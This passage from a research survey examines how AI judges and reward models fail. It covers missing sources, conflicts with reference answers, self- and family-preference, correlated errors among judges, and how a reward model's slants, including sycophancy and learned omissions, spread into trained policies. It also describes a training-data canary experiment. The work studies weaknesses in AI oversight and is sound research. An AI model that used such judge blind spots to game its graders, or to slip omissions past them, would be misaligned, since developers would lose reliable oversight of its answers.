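Fact-by-fact checking also depends on a complete list of facts. Fox and colleagues could take their list from a transcript, but a judge of general knowledge may have to write one from memory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much worse at listing everything in a set than at judging candidates one at a time. In one task, Qwen models had to find which of 15 words fitted a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The largest model had an F1 score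 of 0.77 when judging the words individually and 0.48 when writing out the full set. Reasoning nearly closed this gap for GPT-5.1 in tasks with a simple rule, but it was less reliable for software tests, where no such rule exists.

Having another model review the list may not restore what is missing. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models found extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Such a review could therefore remove wrong items from a list while leaving it incomplete.

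### When the judge doesn't have the fact

Fox and colleagues' judges always had the transcript. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, measured how judges' assessments change without such a source. They gave the same judges the same texts, with and without the material the texts should have relied on.

One of their examples shows how a judge without the source can mistake an unnecessary "I don't know" for proper caution. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system had retrieved a passage giving $100 to $300 per square foot, yet it answered that the cost couldn't be determined from what it had found. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the price range.

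The researchers also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported by a document or not. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Providing the document made much more difference than using a stronger judge, even though Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the three, costs 10 to 17 times as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest.

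On news summaries, a judge that hadn't seen the article flagged 80% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had. These rates are high partly because the researchers asked each judge three times and counted every complaint. Still, the difference suggests that a judge with a knowledge gap might penalise a correct fact because it can't confirm it. In the wasp sting example, answer B could lose because the warning about throat swelling looks unfounded.

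Acting on such complaints can make answers worse. In one test, a model revised its answers after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the model had to follow. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

A judge may not need the whole source to find wrong statements. In a set of answers to questions, a judge shown only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, kept 98% of its ability to find errors, though false alarms rose slightly. This method would probably work badly for omissions, because the source sentence containing an omitted fact may not be close to any claim in the answer, so the judge might not see it.

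Many developers give the judge a reference answer instead of a source. Kumar and colleagues found that this helped with questions that have one right answer but not with summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Material given to the judge | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
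| Both | 0.618 | 0.90 |

A news article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge tended to flag correct sentences that the reference summary didn't include. If a model with a deliberate gap wrote the reference, the judge might penalise any answer that supplied the missing fact. The researchers didn't test this.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions from their theory before running their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets. Their measurements are therefore more reliable than their explanation. Most of their tests also concerned wrong statements, so they show that ignorance weakens a judge, but not how much it affects whether the judge notices omissions.

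One unexpected result suggests that a judge may rely on its own opinion when it has no source to check. On factual questions, a judge that saw only the answer flagged 20% of the correct ones. When it also saw the question, it flagged 54%. The two prompts differed in other wording too, but the researchers suspect that the judge used the question to form its own answer and marked down any that disagreed.

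### When the judge disagrees with the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University and LG AI Research tested whether an AI judge will follow a reference answer that contradicts what it has learned.

The researchers started with a question and a correct reference answer, such as how many campuses the University of California has (10). They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as 126. GPT-4o wrote two full-sentence answers, one giving each number. The judge graded both answers against the correct reference and then against the swapped one, and was told to mark an answer correct only if it matched the reference. With the swapped reference, it should have accepted 126 and rejected 10. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judge's own answer.

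The study tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table shows results for some of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, with wrong references drawn at random from other questions.

| Judge | Accuracy with correct reference | Accuracy with swapped reference | Accepted answers that matched the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% |
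| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o's verdicts hardly depended on whether an answer matched the swapped reference. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched, although it had written them itself, and about 86% of those that contradicted the reference. Random swaps can produce absurd references. When GPT-5 wrote more plausible wrong ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

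The judges could evidently do the task, because a judge's accuracy hardly fell when the swapped reference was a wrong answer it had given itself. Accuracy fell when the reference conflicted with the judge's own answer. The drop was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person instead of an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges follow a reference more readily when their own knowledge is weak.

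Prompting helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, and in the examples the researchers read, GPT-4o used its own knowledge to dispute the reference. Models trained to reason did better, and GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. Newer judges may therefore follow references well, but a developer who uses a small or old model to save money can't assume that it will.

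Answer keys contain mistakes, so a judge's ability to reject a bad reference is often useful. But a judge with wrong information could reject a correct reference in the same way.

### What this implies for a judge with a deliberate gap

None of these studies used a judge that a developer had deliberately made ignorant, so we can only infer what they imply about deliberate gaps. If a developer had filtered a subject out of a judge's pretraining data, supplying the missing fact would probably help, because the judge may have no firm answer of its own that conflicts with the reference. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use missing facts when the prompt supplied them.

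However, a filtered model sometimes fills the gap with something false. The model that described bone cysts as bacteria might mark down an answer that described them correctly, even with a correct reference beside it. A judge seems even more likely to conflict with the reference if training has taught it to say something else instead, as with DeepSeek-R1's stock answers about Taiwan. Supplying the fact might not overcome such a slant.

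When Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on clinical notes, the judges had the whole transcript and still overlooked what was missing from the notes. Adding a textbook chapter to a judge's prompt would leave the same problem. Asking the judge a separate question about each important fact should work better, provided the list of facts comes from a source without the knowledge gap. If a judge with the gap writes the list itself, the missing subject probably won't be on it.

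At Fox and colleagues' prices, adding such checks to training would cost about $45,000 per 100,000 answers with the pipeline and $4,600 with the single prompt. The pipeline would cost less per answer if a developer sampled many answers to the same question, because one list of facts could be used to check them all.

A judge that compares two answers side by side may notice omissions more easily, because one answer may include a fact that the other leaves out. In the wasp sting example, answer B contains the warning, so the judge can assess that warning even if it would never have noticed the omission in A. Fox and colleagues' judges scored each note separately, so their results don't show how much comparison would help. Comparison also helps only if some of the answers include the fact. If the policy has the same gap as the judge, every answer it writes may omit the warning, and comparing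 them wouldn't reveal the omission.

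## Where do the slants of judges and reward models come from?

Reward models inherit some of their slants from the language models they are built on, and preference training often removes only part of these. Judges also favour text written by themselves, by related models and by those models' students, apparently because such text is familiar to them. The evidence on both points concerns preferences. No published study seems to test whether a reward model inherits a deliberate knowledge gap in the same way.

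### "Love" and "Freedom"

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it inherits that model's slants. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such slants in ten leading open reward models. Six were based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models.

Their method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in the vocabulary as the answer, so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had noticed that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

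To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion words concern relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers used 27 prompts that asked for the best thing, each worded differently, and another 27 that asked for the worst, then compared how the reward models ranked the words.

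Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so it can't come from each family scoring certain words highly whatever the question. The families' averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

The two model families differ in degree. On average, communion words filled 5 of the top ten places for Gemma-based models and 3.7 for Llama-based ones, while agency words filled none for Gemma and 2.3 for Llama. A second word list, on moral values, gave less clear results. For example, Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher both for the best thing and for the worst. The study compared the two families only with each other, so it can't show which is further from human preferences.

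### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The ten reward models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models. They calculated how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the lists. The same split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it was there before any preference training.

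They then searched the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between two language models, by treating the difference as if it were a reward. The idea comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against penalty is

π_trained(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

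Here π(y|x) is a model's probability of answering y to prompt x, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_trained(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The formula can be applied to almost any two models, even if neither came from the other, and gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. Christian and colleagues asked which reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

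The raw log-ratio is a poor guide, because most of the vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer. Suppose Gemma gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million. The log-ratio is 6.9, ten times that of a token whose probability doubles from 20% to 40%. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

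score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The junk token now scores about 0.000003 and the other about 0.2. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score recovered these words at least as well as the seven alternatives they tried.

Among the 85,517 tokens that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the difference generally grew with size. All these comparisons used the "greatest thing ever" question, so they are weaker evidence about other values.

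### How much preference data removes the difference?

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference comparisons, the difference between the two models shrank during roughly the first third of training, then levelled off without disappearing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model moved towards "marriages" and "families".

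They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The amount of data mattered more than its source, and they estimated that it took at least about 100,000 comparisons to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma.

Other reward models kept their slants for longer. One based on Qwen favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 comparisons. Other researchers trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed strikingly. Their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the model's preferences too.

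Training a reward model on many comparisons is therefore only weak evidence that its slant is gone. But the experiments covered only small reward models trained with LoRA, and training all the weights might remove more of the slant.

### Judges that favour their relatives' students

A judge is often just a language model with a grading prompt. Such a judge hasn't had the extra training that makes a reward model, so it grades with the preferences it already has. One result is preference leakage, in which a judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The two may be the same model or belong to the same family, such as GPT. One may also have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

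Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned student models on each set of answers, starting from pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B that had not yet learned from another assistant. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

For each student, the researchers compared its win rate under its own teacher, W_own, with its average win rate under both teachers, W_avg:

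excess = (W_own − W_avg) / W_avg

The preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins, W_avg would be 50% and the score 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. If two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. With Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. But with GPT-4o and Llama, they were −0.1% and 1.7%, so a judge doesn't always favour its own student. Perhaps these two models rate similar answers highly.

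The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the writer of the training data. These results are for Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relationship of the writer to the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
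| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

In the second row, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the data for a new Mistral student. The judges' bias was almost as strong as if they had written the data themselves. A developer who checked only which model wrote the training data would miss the student's connection to the judge.

Leakage was much weaker when the teachers only graded. The score fell to 5.2% in one variant, where the teachers chose between pairs of existing answers and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

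The judges favored their own students' answers even though, when asked to pick them out, they did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small text classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Much of the trace was stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

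Rewriting isn't a dependable remedy, though. Li and colleagues also collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. Paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's excess of errors in favour of such models. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set cut the excess from 17.8 points to 7.3.

### Are the relatives' answers simply better?

The preference leakage score partly rules out the possibility that a judge rates models related to it highly because their answers are good. Both judges score the same answers, and quality alone can't make each favour a different student. The score doesn't show which judge is wrong.

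In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) similarly held the answer fixed, but with newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

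Simple win rates would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges usually ranked it first too, and its bias was a moderate 0.97 positions. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 19% of comparisons, but still ranked it higher than the other judges did. The judges showed bias even though the names of the models that wrote the answers were hidden. Showing the names on a subset of questions slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet known which judges' rankings clinicians would support.

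Another explanation is that a judge votes for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely it was to vote for that answer over a better one. Then they repeated the measurement with another model's bad answer to the same question in place of the judge's. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own bad answer than for the other model's.

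They applied this test to the methods of four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. For open-ended questions, which have no answer key, they used data from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures a judge's bias by how far its judgments differ from those of "gold" judges, used as a stand-in for true quality. The table shows how much support some of the judges gave their own inferior answers on one set of these questions.

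| Judge | Support for its own inferior answer | Left after subtracting support for another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest of the three Qwen judges was as likely to vote for another model's bad answer as for its own, even though it appeared to favor itself the most. The largest judge chose bad answers less often, but a larger share of its errors came from true self-preference.

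In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another in pairs, never grading their own outputs. Each family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. It made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The study also used human verdicts as an independent check on quality. Accounting for these verdicts did not shrink the effect on the answers where the two annotators agreed. They agreed on only two-thirds of the items, however, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

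Not every study finds self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent judges gave to their own and others' answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, while a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Studies may disagree partly because some use scores and others use ranks. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0–5 scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

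When judges prefer answers from their own model family, familiarity seems to explain much of the preference. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of an answer if it came from their own family. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it fits Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models' preferences also followed the probabilities of the language models they were built on.

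### Mistakes that judge and student share

A judge that favors the style of related models has a slant. For knowledge gaps, it matters more whether the judge and the student lack the same knowledge. Without a reference answer, a judge is liable to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself and to reject a right answer that it would not have given.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time; random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades were too high for less accurate models, especially those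 from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that answer as they do, including models from other families. They measured similarity as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Across nine judges, a model more similar to the judge got higher marks even after the researchers allowed for its accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

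Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the variation in their average verdict is about what one would get from

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They were right over 90% of the time, but their few errors tended to coincide. Combining frontier and open-weight judges gave more independent verdicts, though the most varied panel was slightly less accurate than those three models (91.5% against 93.3%).

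*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports the closest test of a shared blind spot. Yue and Vance used judges from several laboratories to train students to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. When one judge rejected a correct answer on the main question set, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges had the same blind spot.

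These judges had the facts. One of them gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic. But Yue and Vance had set a strict threshold to stop the judge from rewarding wrong answers, so it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. This turned a mild doubt about one kind of question into near-total rejection. With this Qwen judge, a Llama student learned to withhold 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and a Qwen student 82%, so the blind spot passed even when the judge and student were unrelated.

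### Would a reward model inherit a knowledge gap?

A direct test would build reward models from two versions of the same language model, one pretrained on the full data and the other on data with a subject filtered out. Both reward models would get the same preference training, and researchers would then compare how well they score right and wrong answers on that subject.

An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They suspected that their filtered models might be doing badly on the biology exam because its format was unfamiliar, so they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on examples of the format, after removing any that might teach the missing biology. The filtered model still scored significantly lower. Training on the format did not make up for the missing facts, and training to score answers probably wouldn't either, unless the preference comparisons covered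 the missing subject. A reward model with such a gap might score answers on that subject by their style or length.

The studies of shared mistakes suggest that a judge from another company does little to protect against ordinary errors. It might work better against a deliberate gap, because one developer's decision to filter out a subject doesn't affect another developer's model. That advantage disappears if both developers filter out the same subject, which is most likely for subjects that many developers consider dangerous, such as biological weapons.

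## How much of a reward model's slant reaches the model it trains?

How much of a reward model's slant reaches the policy depends on how hard the developer trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, and on how often the policy already does what the slant favours. In theory, a tiny difference in score can change behaviour a great deal. In one experiment at Google, very little of a reward model's slant got through. In another, student models withheld nearly every answer of a kind that their judge usually rejected. Nobody seems to have trained a policy against a judge with a deliberate knowledge gap and then measured what the policy leaves out, so any estimate for omissions has to rest on theory and on experiments with slants and refusals.

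### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model usually tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under π_ref by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, as in Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma with Llama.

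Take two answers to the same question, A and B, and suppose A scores d points more. Moving a small amount of probability, ε, from B to A raises the average reward by ε · d. It also changes the penalty by

ε · β · [ log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ]

The further A has already risen above its old probability, the more the next move costs. It pays to keep moving probability to A until the cost of another move equals the gain. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

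π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp( d / β )

So a score gap of d between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(d/β). *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to show how a reward model's mistakes can distort a policy.

Suppose a model can give either a full or an abridged answer, and the reward model scores the abridged one 0.1 higher. The table shows how often the best policy would give the abridged answer.

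| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Abridged answers, starting from 50% | Abridged answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Halving the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the multiplier. The model's behavior before training matters just as much, since a model that rarely abridges its answers barely changes unless the penalty is very weak. The size of the reward model's slant is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to the size of the policy's slant.

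### When the judge lacks the fact

In the wasp sting example, only answer B warns about throat swelling. If the judge lacks that fact and scores both answers equally, d is zero and the odds don't change. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.

Now suppose the judge also gives short answers an extra 0.1 points. If the reference model leaves out the warning half the time, the policy leaves it out 73% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 88% at 0.05. A judge that knew the fact might give the warning 0.3 points, enough to outweigh the brevity bonus and put answer B ahead by 0.2. At a β of 0.1, the policy would then include the warning 88% of the time.

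The damage would be greater if the judge penalized the warning as unfounded. Kumar and colleagues' judges often did this to correct sentences when they couldn't see the source.

A common training method could make a small bonus matter more than the formula suggests. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose four of eight answers omit the warning and the scores differ only because of brevity. A lead of 0.01 points then has almost the same effect as a lead of a whole point. If the judge had the fact, the scores would also differ for a reason other than brevity.

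Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling, in which they sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. If the shorter answer always scores higher, even slightly, and half of all answers omit the warning, the highest-scoring of four answers lacks it 94% of the time.

Some judges only approve or reject. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if such a judge never rejects a good answer, the share of good answers among those selected approaches

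p / ( p + (1 − p) · a )

as the number of samples grows. Here p is the share of good answers before selection and a is the share of bad answers that the judge approves. A judge that never notices a missing fact approves every incomplete answer, so a is 1 and selection achieves nothing. The best method in Fox and colleagues' test of medical notes flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission. With a judge like that, and half the answers complete to begin with, no amount of sampling would raise the share of complete answers above about 61%.

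### Which slants grow

The two-answer example extends to any behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that the best policy shows a behaviour more often than the reference model by exactly

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where g is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, r is the reward, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. The covariance is positive when answers with the behaviour tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). With a strong penalty, it is enough to compare average scores. With a weak one, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate, so a behaviour can spread even if its average score is lower.

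Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each one, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A reward model that favours correction on most prompts can therefore encourage sycophancy on many others. By the same reasoning, a judge that rewards completeness on average could still encourage omissions on one subject.

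The theorem applies regardless of why an answer scores well, so a slant can grow even if the reward model doesn't share it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that selecting answers with unbiased reward models still made a bias more common when the biased answers also tended to be better. The bias did not grow in a separate test where bias and quality were unrelated. So if a judge lacks a fact, omissions of that fact could spread because the policy's better-written answers happen to leave it out.

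Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest correction that would stop a behaviour from growing, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that shows it. In the two-answer example, that amount is the abridged answer's 0.1-point lead. They didn't train a model with this correction. It also requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour, and AI judges are poor at detecting omissions.

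### Why so little got through in one experiment

The formula describes the best possible policy, but real training may stop far short of it. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) measured a slant in both the reward model and the policy. The study tested whether an outsider could tell that a company had trained a model on documents its users had uploaded.

Researchers at Google trained small models to answer questions about documents and summarise meetings. In 1% of the training examples, they added a marker to the document and a distinctive pattern, such as a string of random capitals, to the answer. When the marker was present, simulated feedback slightly favoured answers with the pattern.

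The reward models clearly learned this preference. When the marker was present, they scored an answer with the pattern 0.48 points higher on the question-answering data and 0.53 points higher on the meetings. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by only about 0.08 and 0.12 respectively, which made the pattern about 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues divided the policy figures by the reward-model figures and concluded that 17% to 23% of the signal had reached the policies.

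That percentage is hard to interpret because the two figures have different units. If the researchers had doubled every score and β, the best policy would have stayed the same, but the percentage would have halved. The percentage isn't comparable to the transmission ratio of 0.25 for French replies in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, because that ratio is based on the same behaviour in teacher and student.

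Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01 with one training algorithm and 0.04 with the other. By the formula, a score difference of 0.48 could then raise the pattern's log-probability by up to 48 or 12, unless the pattern became almost certain first. The measured rise was less than 1% of either figure. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model explains why so little of the slant came through, but a penalty this weak should have allowed a far larger shift.

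A likelier explanation is that training ended long before the policy came close to the optimum. Training went through the data only once, and few examples contained the marker. When the researchers reduced the share of marked examples from 1% to 0.1%, the effect almost disappeared.

A policy also learns only from answers it writes, whereas the formula assumes it can try every possible answer. A model almost never writes a particular string of random capitals without being told to. Chen and colleagues therefore added an instruction to the marked questions telling the model to insert the pattern, so that some answers would contain it and could be rewarded.

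Omissions might pass more easily than strange patterns for this reason. If a policy mentions throat swelling in half its answers, training has plenty of answers with and without it to compare. It would be harder to teach a policy to state a fact it almost never mentions. The experiment didn't test either case, since it rewarded only an added pattern.

Its results also varied a good deal between training runs. Some policies shifted clearly, while others were indistinguishable from policies trained without the documents. If one run shows no inherited slant, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next run won't show one.

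### What twelve verdicts can do

Yue and Vance found much stronger transfer in their trivia experiment, in which students learned to withhold the capitals of former states. A student earned one point for an answer the judge accepted, nothing for one it rejected, and half a point for "I don't know".

To establish the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts based on one judge's rejections. Only twelve of the 750 training questions asked for a former state's capital that the student could name. The researchers changed the verdicts on those twelve answers and left the rest of the list the same. The table shows how many of the other former-state capitals the students withheld, out of those they knew before training.

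| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Withheld by Llama student | Withheld by Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

These graders were strict and also rejected many other correct answers. With a more lenient list, rejecting all twelve raised the share that Llama withheld, from 5% to 90%. The students kept answering questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

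The students of the strict judges could still name most of the capitals for which they had answered "I don't know". When Yue and Vance prevented that answer, the Llama students gave the right capital in 95% of those cases and the Qwen students in 90%.

The students didn't simply copy their judges' rejection rates. The next table compares how often some of the judges rejected the Llama student's correct answers with how often the trained student withheld them. The last column gives the transmission ratio.

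| Judge | Capitals of | Judge rejects | Student withholds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, strict | Former states | 63% | 91% | 1.4 |
| OLMo, strict | Former states | 84% | 89% | 1.1 |
| OLMo, strict | Present-day states | 46% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, lenient | Former states | 30% | 42% | 1.4 |
| OLMo, lenient | Former states | 44% | 7% | 0.2 |

When a judge rejected most answers of one kind, the Llama student usually withheld nearly all of them, including many that the judge would have accepted. It often withheld very few when the judge rejected only a minority. The lenient Qwen judge was an exception, with the share withheld ranging from 10% to 68% across five runs. The Qwen student amplified its judges' rejections less often than the Llama student did.

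Strictness alone explains part of the loss. A strict grader that rejected correct answers at random made Llama withhold about half of the former-state capitals. With lenient graders that rejected at random, Llama withheld only 4% to 5%. It withheld 42% under the Qwen judge, which was also lenient, so most of that loss comes from which answers the judge rejected.

Students learned almost none of the grader's knowledge about individual answers. Yue and Vance also trained students with a correct answer key and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. On new questions, this knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Scores can only favour answers that the student already gives, and the student has to answer new questions without the grader. Similarly, Chen and colleagues hid random text in their documents, and reinforcement learning left no detectable trace of it in the policy. A knowledgeable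 judge is therefore unlikely to fill a gap in a policy's knowledge by scoring its answers.

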